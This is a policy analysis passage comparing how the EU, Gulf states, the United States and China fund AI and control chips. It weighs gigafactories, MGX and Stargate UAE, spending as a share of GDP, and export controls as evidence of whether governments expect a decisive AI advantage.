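European officials rarely talk about dominance. Agence Europe's *European Commission announces €200 billion AI investment initiative* reported that von der Leyen wanted Europe to be "one of the leading AI continents", which allows for other leaders. In 2025 she called a European AI "essential for our future independence". On its *AI Gigafactories* page, the Commission promises "technological autonomy and resilience". Older plans put more weight on ethical and trustworthy AI, though the InvestAI announcement still described the gigafactories as a partnership for developing "trustworthy" AI.

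Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, used stronger words in *The future of European competitiveness*, his 2024 report for the Commission. He called Europe's situation an "existential challenge", but he was writing about slow productivity growth. On AI, he mainly wanted European industries such as carmaking and pharmaceuticals to adopt it quickly. He thought it was too late for Europe to build rivals to the biggest American cloud companies.

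A remark by Mihails Kozlovs, who led the 2024 audit, may be the closest an EU institution has come to describing AI as a decisive advantage. In a statement from the European Court of Auditors, he warned that "there is a risk that the winner takes it all". But he was arguing for better coordination and faster investment, and the report's recommendations were about targets, tracking and support for small companies.

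The spending fits industrial policy best. The EU gives many countries a share of the work, wants the sites to pay for themselves, and hopes steady orders will help a European chip industry grow. The other main purpose is to reduce the risk of depending on foreign technology, and officials have become more open about it. ChinaTechNews' *EU offers 10 billion euros for seven AI gigafactories* (2026) reports their fear that foreign governments could "weaponise" that dependence.

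The gigafactories would only partly protect Europe against losing access to American technology. The Commission has signed letters of intent for chips with three American companies, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm (european.cloud, 2026). If the US government blocked chip sales to Europe, the chips already installed would keep working, so hospitals and factories could still run their AI for some years. But Europe could not replace those chips or add more, and capacity that American cloud companies had rented might not comply with the EU's sovereignty rules.

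The gigafactories could also support a bid for the frontier, since the tender covers training frontier models. But it doesn't require operators to train one, and they could use the machines to run customer service agents instead. Europe's spending is also compatible with officials believing that AI confers a decisive advantage but having privately given up on winning it, like a laggard too far behind in the contest model. They might still pay for the same insurance.

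### Can the EU reveal a preference at all?

A sceptic could object that the EU's budget is very weak evidence of what Europeans believe, because the EU lacks the powers of a state. Its budget is about 1 per cent of the members' combined income, and governments fix its limits for seven years at a time. The auditors noted that the EU's role in industrial policy and research is largely to coordinate or support what its members do. Matching the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy would cost about €75 billion a year, or roughly two-fifths of the EU budget. The Commission could not spend that much on AI even if all its officials believed that AI would confer a decisive advantage.

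That is a good reason not to judge the Commission by its budget, but it doesn't apply to the member states, which can raise taxes and borrow. They can also act together when they are frightened enough. In 2020 they agreed to borrow about €800 billion to recover from the pandemic, and in 2025 they agreed to raise up to €150 billion for defence loans. They have proposed nothing on that scale for AI, and some needed an extra two months to approve their part of the gigafactory money.

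Even so, member states could be spending little partly because each has a reason to wait for the others to pay. If Germany paid for a European AGI project, the other 26 countries would share many of the benefits. Defence has the same problem, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave governments a visible threat to respond to.

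## Are the Gulf states buying dominance or access?

Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia are mostly buying access to American AI and a share of its profits. They supply money, land and electricity in return for chips, cloud services and stakes in the companies that train frontier models. Neither is making a serious attempt to build AGI first.

The Gulf states could hardly win such a race alone. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), which includes Abu Dhabi, produces roughly $550 billion a year, less than the $600 billion that each rival spends in the contest example. When a country is that far behind, the size of its budget is a poor guide to its beliefs, and what it buys is better evidence.

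### Who owns what

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, oversees much of Abu Dhabi's AI business. He controls G42, an AI company that builds data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). He also chairs MGX, which buys stakes in AI companies. MGX's founding partners are G42 and Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds.

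MGX invests outside money as well as Abu Dhabi's. In July 2026 it closed a $49 billion fund, one of the largest ever for AI (Ya Libnan, *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever*, 2026). Its backers include foreign pension funds, and MGX plans to invest up to $10 billion a year (卜, *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*, citing Bloomberg). The $49 billion is therefore not all public money, and MGX has not yet spent it all.

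Saudi Arabia's main sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched Humain in May 2025 to build data centres and sell AI services. The state oil company, Aramco, has a 49 per cent stake in Humain, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

Qatar has been less prominent. Its sovereign fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, joined a $13 billion funding round for Anthropic in September 2025. That December the fund's AI subsidiary, Qai, announced a $20 billion venture with Brookfield, the Canadian investor that had also promised money to France. The $20 billion includes Brookfield's share, so it is another case of mobilised investment.

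### Pledges and payments

| Commitment | Date | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE investment in the United States | March 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Pledged over ten years, for AI and other industries |
| Humain and the chipmaker AMD | May 2025 | Up to $10 billion | Announced, with some systems running |
| Stargate UAE | May 2025 | $30 billion | Under construction |
| MGX's first fund | July 2026 | $49 billion | Committed by investors, partly invested |
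| Purchase of Aligned, an American data-centre company | July 2026 | $40 billion | Completed by MGX and its partners |
| State loans to Humain | November 2026 | Up to $667 million | Signed |

The $1.4 trillion pledge is the largest of these figures and the least informative. Spread evenly over ten years, it would require $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the UAE's GDP. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* puts AI "at the center" of the pledge but doesn't give AI's share.

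Completed purchases are better evidence, though their reported values also overstate what Abu Dhabi paid. MGX bought Aligned with the American investor BlackRock and others, and *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition* (Rahman, 2026) gives the $40 billion as Aligned's enterprise value, which includes its debts. MGX also helped lead a $30 billion round for Anthropic in February 2026 and a $122 billion round for OpenAI in March, but those totals cover all the investors.

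MGX's profits give a better idea of its holdings. Varghese reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic shares on 19 November 2026, soon after Anthropic listed on the stock market. If Anthropic was still worth roughly the $965 billion investors valued it at in May, MGX owned at least 2 per cent of it. The investment has done very well, but the stake is far too small to give MGX control of Anthropic.

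The Saudi sums are smaller. In November 2026 the kingdom's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million, as reported in Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). About $293 million of that is for processors using 25 megawatts, and $373 million is for power lines and substations that could serve up to 1 gigawatt, 40 times as much. At the same price per megawatt, filling the whole gigawatt with processors would cost almost $12 billion, most of which Humain has yet to finance.

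### How the Stargate campus works

In May 2025 President Trump and the UAE's president announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first project is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster named after the data-centre venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

G42 is building the cluster through its subsidiary Khazna. OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, Nvidia will supply its GB300 processors, and Cisco will supply the networking equipment, according to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE*. SoftBank is also backing it. The partners have not announced how they will split the $30 billion cost, but G42, as the builder, presumably bears a good part of it.

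Building the campus does not entitle the Emiratis to decide who uses it. According to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the two governments reserved its computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. Those companies can then sell services to customers within about 2,000 miles, an area with nearly half the world's population. The UAE is one of those customers. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI promised to make ChatGPT available nationwide and to help the government use AI in health care, education and energy, but it did not offer the UAE a copy of its models' weights.

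Washington also wanted political concessions. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and bring its national security rules closer to American ones. It also promised to pay for data centres in the United States "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE", in the White House's words, quoted in MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus*. At Stargate's price of $30 billion per gigawatt, the full campus and its American counterpart would cost $300 billion, though lenders and private investors could supply much of that.

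It is hard to tell how far the UAE has kept the promise to match. Buying Aligned gave MGX a share of existing American data centres but added no computing power. The $5 billion that the group committed for expansion does count, as does some of Mubadala's investment in Crusoe, an American company building large sites in Texas and Wyoming. UAE Preferred, a site that promotes the country to investors, puts that deal at $1.4 billion. In return, Washington also agreed to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025).

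The campus was not yet in normal service in early December 2026. A year earlier, The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) reported Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, as saying that the first 200 megawatts would be ready in that quarter. The UAE embassy's website promised 500 megawatts during the year. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported in December that Khazna had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was about to commission them, testing the power, cooling and computers before customers could use them. A delay of a few months is short for a building site in a country that had been under missile attack, but 200 megawatts is only 4 per cent of the planned campus.

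Electricity may limit the rest. The full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

### Chips with conditions

When the two presidents announced the campus, Gulf companies needed American export licences to buy the best AI chips. *Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and others strike deals with Saudi Arabia's Humain* reported that Nvidia had agreed that month to ship 18,000 GB300s to Humain. The US Commerce Department did not announce approvals for Humain and G42 until November 2025. According to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, both companies could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which seems to mean 35,000 each. They had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the department would keep checking that they did.

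Humain later planned to run about 27,000 Nvidia processors on 84 megawatts. By that rough measure, 35,000 chips would need about 110 megawatts, a little over half the capacity of the Abu Dhabi campus's first phase, and the full 5 gigawatts would support about 1.6 million chips. The first approval let G42 start work on the campus but left it dependent on Washington for nearly everything that came later.

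As part of its security measures, G42 is testing a system that cryptographically tracks the work on its processors and gives American partners a live view of who is using them. Jacob Helberg, who told Reuters in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI, is now the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs. He said the system could give American policymakers "total transparency". The UAE embassy, which has an interest in making the checks sound thorough, published this account.

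In July 2026 the United States stopped requiring licences for advanced chips for the Emirati government and approved companies, including G42, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026). But Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) stresses that Washington still approves each company by name. Washington can change the list of approved companies even though the UAE has the status of a trusted ally.

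In its Federal Register notice (2026), the Commerce Department defended the rule mainly on military grounds, citing decades of cooperation against Iran and the UAE's position as a major defence partner. It also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX. MGX had used a digital currency issued by a company linked to Trump's family to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and wanted the commerce secretary to testify about the risks to national security, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The Binance deal doesn't prove that money influenced the rule. Neither the military reasons nor the business ties have much to do with who will reach AGI first.

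### Is access the real motive?

A state that mainly wanted access to AI would probably buy small stakes in several rival developers, rely on foreign chips and rarely try to train the strongest models itself. The Gulf states have done all of this. MGX has invested in the rival developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Humain has ordered processors from Nvidia, and its AMD systems were serving customers by August 2026, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure as AMD Instinct systems go live*.

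However, a shareholder in Anthropic has a claim on its profits but no right to use its best model, let alone copy the weights. Access comes from export licences and contracts such as the Stargate deal. If AGI makes one of these companies enormously rich, Abu Dhabi's shares will still bring it some of the money, even if it gets none of the power.

An investor with no interest in access might buy the same shares. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that investing in Anthropic over several rounds had kept the average price attractive, a reason any fund manager would give. MGX has also invested in Databricks, which makes data software, and Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs. Foreign pension funds presumably joined MGX's fund to earn returns, not to secure computing power for the Emirates. Profit explains MGX's portfolio well but not the Emirates' diplomacy, since a fund can buy shares in American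 companies without its government cutting AI ties with China.

The data centres also make sense as a way to earn money after oil. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export business, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). The evidence from Saudi Arabia is stronger. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 of the 84 megawatts in Humain's expansion with Nvidia are for an unnamed American customer. Humain's first customer for a much larger campus at Neom, on the Red Sea, is Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). The Saudi government would probably not rent out 60 per cent of a new expansion to an American company if it were assembling computing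 power for its own AGI project.

Military protection is another plausible motive, especially for the UAE. The Stargate site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Once Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI depend on expensive equipment in the Emirates, they have a reason to want Washington to defend the country. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) describes the chip approvals as part of a US strategy of "Compute Diplomacy", so Washington apparently also sees the chips as a way to strengthen alliances.

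### Falcon and K2

Abu Dhabi has trained some models of its own, which could suggest that it wants to reach the frontier. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre there, released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open-weight models. It had 180 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and learned from 3.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so Falcon needed

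6 × (1.8 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a fifth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, which had come out six months earlier. It was a serious effort for a country of about ten million people.

Emirati developers have since put more emphasis on efficiency. In September 2025 G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They built it by further training a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which is much cheaper than training one from scratch. The university has since trained a larger K2 model from scratch, so Abu Dhabi is still making its own models. But these models are far smaller than frontier models, and the UAE has offered most of its new computing capacity to American companies.

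The UAE's Falcon and K2 models look more like insurance than an attempt at dominance. Building them keeps skilled researchers in the country and gives the government models to use if foreign suppliers cut it off. It also makes the UAE a better-informed buyer, because people who have trained a model can judge what they are buying.

### Data centres as targets

The war with Iran exposed a weakness in the Gulf's offer by showing that data centres there are vulnerable to attack. American and Israeli strikes began in February 2026, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against neighbours that hosted American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of the site.

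Emirati officials responded by rethinking the campus. Reuters' sources, quoted by The Straits Times, said the first phase would go ahead with better protection but the remaining data centres would probably be spread around the country. Officials were considering building some underground and putting the most sensitive ones inside mountains. They also wanted drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming and blast-resistant concrete. G42 said work was going as planned and that it reviewed the details continually. Reuters could not find out how much the changes would cost or how long they would take.

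Spreading the sites out would make them harder to destroy but, like China's scattered data centres, less suitable for training a frontier model. The new plan therefore suits a business selling AI services better than it suits an AGI project.

The plan is also evidence of what Washington believes. If each of the 1.6 million processors planned for the full campus matched five Nvidia H100s, the campus would have the computing power of 8 million H100s, about 30 per cent of what Berg and Ho imagined for an American Manhattan Project. Putting that much computing power within range of Iranian missiles would be reckless if Washington expected it to decide who dominates the world. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick praised the campus for extending "the world's leading American tech stack" to a partner. He was talking about dominance of a market, which a country can lose and regain.

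### What if the supplier wins?

Access is least reliable when the Gulf states would need it most. Suppose an American company reached AGI first and the US government used it to gain a decisive advantage. The United States would no longer need Emirati money, and it could tell OpenAI and Oracle to stop serving the UAE. The chips would still be in Abu Dhabi, but American companies run the computers, and the best models might be available only from servers in the United States.

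Washington can already threaten this in a small way. In November 2026 it restricted chip exports to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing to companies from China and some other countries. The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), warns that the bureau might downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion. The UAE had received its improved status only four months before the rule.

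MGX's stakes in rival American developers let Abu Dhabi profit whether OpenAI or Anthropic wins, but they would not help much if China won, or if the US government took over the winning company and ignored its foreign shareholders. The UAE gave up its best hedge against an American cut-off when it agreed to end its AI ties with China. "We are not hedging," its ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in praise of the partnership. MGX does plan to develop up to 3 gigawatts of computing in France with the French AI company Mistral and a state bank, but Mistral will get priority access.

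The strategy is still reasonable for a small country that doubts AI will give anyone a decisive advantage. If Emirati officials see a 10 per cent chance that someone will gain one, and an even chance that the winner would then cut them off, their risk of losing access this way is only 5 per cent. If they put the first chance at 80 per cent, the risk rises to 40 per cent, and they should want much stronger protection than a licence. They might press for an international agreement to stop anyone from gaining such power, or keep ties with both the United States and China for as long as possible. The UAE's choice of a single superpower suggests that its leaders either think a decisive advantage is unlikely or trust the United States to be generous if it wins.

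## How do the totals compare when measured alike?

China's government probably spends more on AI each year than the American and European governments combined. The UAE may spend the most for its size, but only if a sovereign fund's share purchases count. The table gives yearly sums at market exchange rates and leaves out chip factories.

| | AI research | All AI support, including equity and infrastructure | Share of GDP | Stage reached | Confidence |
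|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $3.9–5.1 billion | $6–7 billion | 0.02% | Enacted or obligated | Fairly high |
| China | | $20–60 billion | 0.1–0.3% | Estimated or forecast | Low |
| EU and member states | $1.7–3 billion | $2.3–5 billion | 0.01–0.02% | Budgeted, signed or announced | Medium |
| Gulf states | | Up to $10 billion | Up to 1.8% of the UAE's | Planned, partly invested | Very low |

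The research cell for China is empty because the only usable estimate, up to $10 billion, is for 2018. The lower figure for all Chinese support is the state funds' $184 billion divided across 2015 to 2023. The upper figure is Bank of America's forecast of government capital expenditure for 2025.

The lower European figure includes only AI spending from the EU budget. The upper figure adds the German and French national plans and the member states' half of the funding for the AI factories, but excludes the other 25 countries' own programmes. The Gulf figure is the amount MGX plans to invest in a year, including money from its foreign backers.

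US government spending on AI research rose about 7 per cent from 2024 to 2025, by the National Science and Technology Council's count. Over the same period, the government's whole research budget fell 7.9 per cent after inflation, according to the OECD (2026).

### From 2 trillion yuan to a share of GDP

China's reported data-centre plan shows how much the choice of unit matters. TelecomTV's *China turns to telcos to manage $295bn AI infrastructure plan* puts it at 2 trillion yuan, or $295 billion, over five years, which implies an exchange rate of about 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

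1. Dividing 2 trillion yuan by five gives 400 billion yuan a year.
2. At the market exchange rate, that is $59 billion.
3. China produces about 140 trillion yuan a year, so the plan would take 0.29 per cent of GDP.
4. Many things cost less in China. Economists allow for this with a purchasing-power rate, the number of yuan that buys what a dollar buys in the United States. At roughly 3.5 yuan, the plan is worth $114 billion a year.

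The last figure is too high for data centres, because advanced processors are not cheap in China. Google said it spent about 65 per cent of its infrastructure investment in the third quarter of 2026 on servers and networking and 35 per cent on data centres (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). If the Chinese plan has the same split, equipment would be 260 billion yuan, or $38 billion at the market rate, and construction would be 140 billion yuan, or $40 billion at the purchasing-power rate. The total would be $78 billion, about a third more than the whole plan comes to at the market rate.

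The choice of exchange rate doesn't affect spending as a share of GDP, because the same rate converts both. Adjusting for purchasing power doesn't change who comes first either, because China already leads. But it raises the upper European figure from $5 billion to perhaps $6.6 billion, about level with the United States.

### How the other choices move the ranking

Headline multi-year totals give a very different order. The UAE comes first with its $1.4 trillion pledge, followed by China's $295 billion, the EU's €200 billion (about $230 billion) and the $91.8 billion ceiling on American AI contracts. These totals include other industries, private money and unused contract options, so the ranking mostly shows which governments make the largest announcements.

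Including subsidies for chip factories adds $7.8 billion a year to the American total, bringing it to about $15 billion. China's Big Fund adds about $8.5 billion a year if its three phases are spread over the 12 years since 2014. The European Chips Act, a 2023 law, aims to mobilise €43 billion of public and private money by 2030, or roughly $7 billion a year. China still leads, but its total is two to five times the American total instead of three to ten times. The United States also moves ahead of the Gulf.

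State-owned companies matter most in China. Its three big telecoms operators invested 117.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to Securities Daily's *三大运营商谋篇“词元经济”* (2026). Eastmoney's *花旗：维持三大中资电讯股“买入”评级* (2026) reports that the bank Citi expects AI infrastructure to take about 37 per cent of the operators' investment in 2026 and 60 per cent in 2027. If they invest as much in the second half of 2026 as in the first, Citi's forecast implies AI spending of about 87 billion yuan, or $13 billion, for the year. That sum should grow quickly, since China Mobile alone plans to spend more than 100 billion yuan on AI computing in 2027, according to Li's *China Mobile's US$75 billion 2027 procurement plan signals a seismic shift* (2026).

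A strict count would leave out state companies and the funds' shareholdings, leaving China with $5.6 billion a year in government purchases plus whatever it spends on research. If research spending is anywhere near the 2018 estimate of up to $10 billion, China still leads. If it is only $1 billion or $2 billion, China and the United States are about equal.

A strict count reduces the Gulf states' totals the most. It excludes their sovereign funds and the companies those funds own, and there is no reliable figure for the spending that remains.

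### Where the published comparisons disagree

Stanford's 2026 AI Index counts about $20.4 billion of American public spending on AI from 2013 to 2024 and $3.7 billion in Europe, including $1.6 billion in the United Kingdom. These totals aren't directly comparable, because the American one includes $15.9 billion of grants. The European one leaves grants out because the data aren't systematically available.

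Without the grants, the United States total is about $4.6 billion and Europe's is $3.7 billion. In 2024 alone, Europe's total was higher, at about $1.25 billion against $0.81 billion. This comparison overstates Europe's relative spending because many European contracts report the most that a buyer could spend, whereas the American figures are obligations. Stanford HAI presents the two separately for that reason.

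The OECD's *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects* searches the descriptions of individual grants for AI terms, using 13 databases from eight member countries and the EU. This method would pick up the European grants that Stanford misses, but not Chinese or Gulf spending.

The sources disagree even about the United States. For 2024, Stanford HAI finds $5.05 billion in AI grants, while the National Science and Technology Council counts $3.9 billion for all AI research. The gap is widest for the National Science Foundation, where Stanford HAI finds about $1.9 billion and the council $825 million. Stanford HAI counts an award's obligations from the point where AI first appears in it, so a large biology grant with a small AI component may count almost in full. The council counts only the AI portion, and only within computing research.

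For contracts, Stanford's figure is lower, at $0.81 billion for 2024. The study by Denford and colleagues gives an average of about $2.8 billion a year, but it runs to March 2026 and so includes more of the recent growth. The Pentagon's share is also smaller in Stanford's figures, at 74 per cent of the money obligated through contracts and similar agreements in 2024, compared with 98.9 per cent of contract ceilings in the Denford study.

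### What companies spend

Fitzgerald calculates from company accounts and forecasts that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 and had spent more than $515 billion of it by the end of September. The data company FactSet's estimate, reported in EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026), is closer to $800 billion because it includes finance leases and customers' prepayments. Some of the money has nothing to do with AI. About a third of Amazon's third-quarter investment was outside its cloud business, and much of that presumably went to warehouses and delivery.

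Chinese companies are investing far less. In *Examining China's AI Financing*, Rhodium Group expects them to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2025. Without the state telecoms operators, the total is about $126 billion. The forecast also relies on estimates for TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which publishes no accounts. Goldman Sachs forecast a little over $70 billion, according to The Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*, but that forecast dates from late 2025 and covers only the leading internet companies.

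Company accounts confirm the size of the gap. Alibaba and Tencent together invested 120 billion yuan (about $18 billion) in the second quarter, according to 虎嗅网's *阿里+腾讯，一个季度在AI上砸了1000亿* (2026), which estimates that at least 80 per cent was for AI. The full amount is less than 25 per cent of what Amazon invested in the third quarter.

The American lead in this kind of spending is therefore five or six to one. In 2025 it was about ten to one, according to a Rhodium estimate cited by BOFIT (2026), a Bank of Finland research institute. A widely quoted ratio of 23 to one compares private AI investment in 2025, which *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) gives as $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Such figures mainly measure what AI companies raise from investors, so they miss most of what Tencent or Google builds with its own profits. They may also include some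 of the Chinese state's money.

The US government spends about $1 on AI for every $100 that the big American technology companies invest. China's government spends roughly $16 to $48 for every $100 that companies outside the state telecoms sector invest. The EU has no comparable figure for private capital expenditure. The OECD cites an experimental estimate that AI-related investment in EU countries could have reached €294 billion in 2023, which would put European government spending at about $1 per $100 too. But that measure is very broad, with a total about 2.4 times the venture capital total in the same OECD report, and nobody has applied it to the other governments here. In the Gulf the ratio means little, since the state owns most of the companies that invest.

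The American and Chinese ratios fit the contest model fairly well. If the prize is worth $31 trillion, these figures imply that China's government should start adding money once it puts the chance that the prize is real above about 3 per cent. The US government could put that chance as high as 15 per cent and still sensibly spend nothing. If the race lasts five years at the current pace, the thresholds rise to about 16 per cent for China and more than 70 per cent for the United States. The model overstates the contribution of company investment, but the ratios still suggest that a small American budget is compatible with a fairly strong belief that the prize is real.

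### Which governments reach the Manhattan Project's share?

The next table compares the Manhattan Project and Apollo benchmark of 0.4 per cent of GDP with the basic count and the most generous count that is plausibly defensible.

| | 0.4% of GDP | Basic count | Most generous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $122 billion | $6–7 billion | $61 billion |
| China | $84 billion | $20–60 billion | $97 billion |
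| EU and member states | $86 billion | $2.3–5 billion | $23 billion |
| UAE | $2.2 billion | | $10 billion |

The US government falls short of the benchmark on any reasonable count. It would have to multiply its visible spending by at least 17 to reach it. The generous figure is only half of the benchmark, even though it includes the chip subsidies and counts the Pentagon's whole $46 billion request for AI infrastructure as received and spent in one year. The tax credit for chip factories, which that figure leaves out, would have to cost $61 billion a year to close the gap.

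Europe also falls short of the benchmark, by a factor of at least 17 on the basic count. It reaches about a quarter of the benchmark on the generous count, which includes the Chips Act and treats the €50 billion that the European Commission added to its InvestAI announcement as public money spread over five years. Both counts probably omit AI work within military research. The OECD found that EU governments' defence research budgets grew by 11.5 per cent in 2024, but that growth would have to continue for a very long time to close the gap.

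China's total depends on what is counted. The basic total is between a quarter and three-quarters of the benchmark. The generous total is 0.46 per cent of GDP, and combines Bank of America's upper forecast with the Big Fund, the telecoms operators, government purchases and the 2018 research estimate. It almost certainly counts some data centres twice. Without the telecoms operators, it falls to almost exactly 0.4 per cent, though most of that is still forecasts and old estimates.

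The UAE passes easily if MGX's investments count, even if less than a quarter of the money is Emirati. But the Manhattan Project's factories produced material for a bomb that the US government owned, while much of MGX's money buys minority stakes in American companies.

Counting company investment as well as government spending changes the comparison. The four American companies' investment equals about 2.4 per cent of US GDP, six times the Manhattan Project's share. Chinese companies' investment, at about 0.7 per cent of China's GDP, also exceeds the Manhattan Project's share.

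## Do controls on chips, models and firms show more belief than budgets do?

The American chip controls of 2022 to 2024 are better evidence of belief in a decisive AI advantage than anything in the US budget. Some of the officials behind them feared that the first country to reach AGI would dominate permanently, and they accepted large costs for American companies and allies to slow China down. Most of the evidence since then counts against such a belief. Washington has approved the sale of almost 900,000 advanced chips to China, and Beijing has kept most of them out.

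### A test for measures that cost the treasury little

A government can influence an AI race without spending much, by forbidding a sale or changing a tax rule. In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a processor the company had designed to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use. The Treasury lost only some tax on Nvidia's profits, and the decision does not appear in any AI budget.

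Controls can also be more effective than extra spending. In the contest model, a country that spends $600 billion against a rival's $100 billion has an 86 per cent chance of winning. If export controls halve what the rival's money achieves, the chance rises to 92 per cent. The leader would have to double its spending to get the same improvement. A government that believed AI confers a decisive advantage should therefore want controls even if its companies were already spending enough. Controls help less if the rival responds by building its own chip industry.

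Controls on chips, models and firms cost the treasury little, so a government might impose them without strongly believing that AI confers decisive advantage. How much belief a measure shows depends on what it cost, who bore the cost, and whether the state would have taken it without that belief. Controls that make others pay are weaker evidence than spending from the government's own budget, but they are still some evidence, because officials have to face lobbying from companies and complaints from allies.

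| Measure | Main cost | Who bears it | Other likely motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| US limits on chip sales to China | Lost sales | Chipmakers and allied suppliers | Military security |
| US approval of some chip sales | A stronger rival | The United States, if the race is real | Trade and market share |
| US action to delay or withdraw AI models | Lost time and revenue | AI companies | Fear of misuse |
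| US tax write-offs | Delayed tax revenue | The Treasury | Business investment |
| Chinese limits on importing Nvidia chips | Less computing power | Chinese AI companies | Self-sufficiency |
| Chinese controls on rare earths | Lost exports and damaged trust | Foreign manufacturers and Chinese suppliers | Bargaining over trade |

### Choking off China's chips

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for selling China the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. The rules could also forbid foreign factories to send China advanced chips made with American software or equipment, which practically every advanced factory uses. Chinese companies therefore couldn't avoid the controls just by ordering from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

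*Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said one aim of the U.S. chip export controls was to "strangle" the Chinese AI and supercomputing industries. Three weeks before the controls came out, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips, which does not imply that the lead would be permanent.

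Other officials seem to have gone further. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, senior members of the administration came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would keep control. In January 2025, Axios reported, based on interviews with unnamed top Biden officials, that the administration planned everything it did around stopping China from reaching advanced AI first.

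This better explains why the administration kept tightening the controls than why it began them, because the first rules came out a month before ChatGPT, and Transformer places most of the alarm about AGI after that. But a few of the people who did the early work on the controls had thought about extreme risks for years. Jason Matheny, for example, had studied threats to human survival at Oxford before he worked on technology policy in the White House.

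CSIS also gives a more ordinary reason for controls this broad. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" is meant to give the armed forces access to the best commercial AI, so the United States could not deny chips to the Chinese army while selling them to Alibaba. Even a government worried only about better missiles and drones would have had to restrict sales to both.

CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* identifies two misjudgements in the first rules: officials underestimated how far a developer could get with a large number of weaker chips, and they relied too much on limiting how fast chips could exchange data, a restriction manufacturers could get around. The administration rewrote the rules in October 2023. Rhodium Group called the new version a "big bet" that companies and allies would eventually stop resisting.

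Washington made it easier for allies to agree to export controls. Its December 2024 update exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that had adopted similar controls of their own, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. Dutch and Japanese companies make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, and their governments' controls kept them from taking over the sales that American firms had lost. The same update added 140 organisations in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to a trade blacklist.

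The controls were expensive because they restricted one of the country's most successful industries in one of its largest markets, and the administration kept them in place for more than two years while the companies protested. That is stronger evidence of belief than a research budget of about $4 billion. However, the United States and its allies also limited sales of computers and machine tools to the Soviet bloc from 1949 until after the Cold War, without needing to believe that a single invention would settle the contest.

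### A worldwide licensing system that never began

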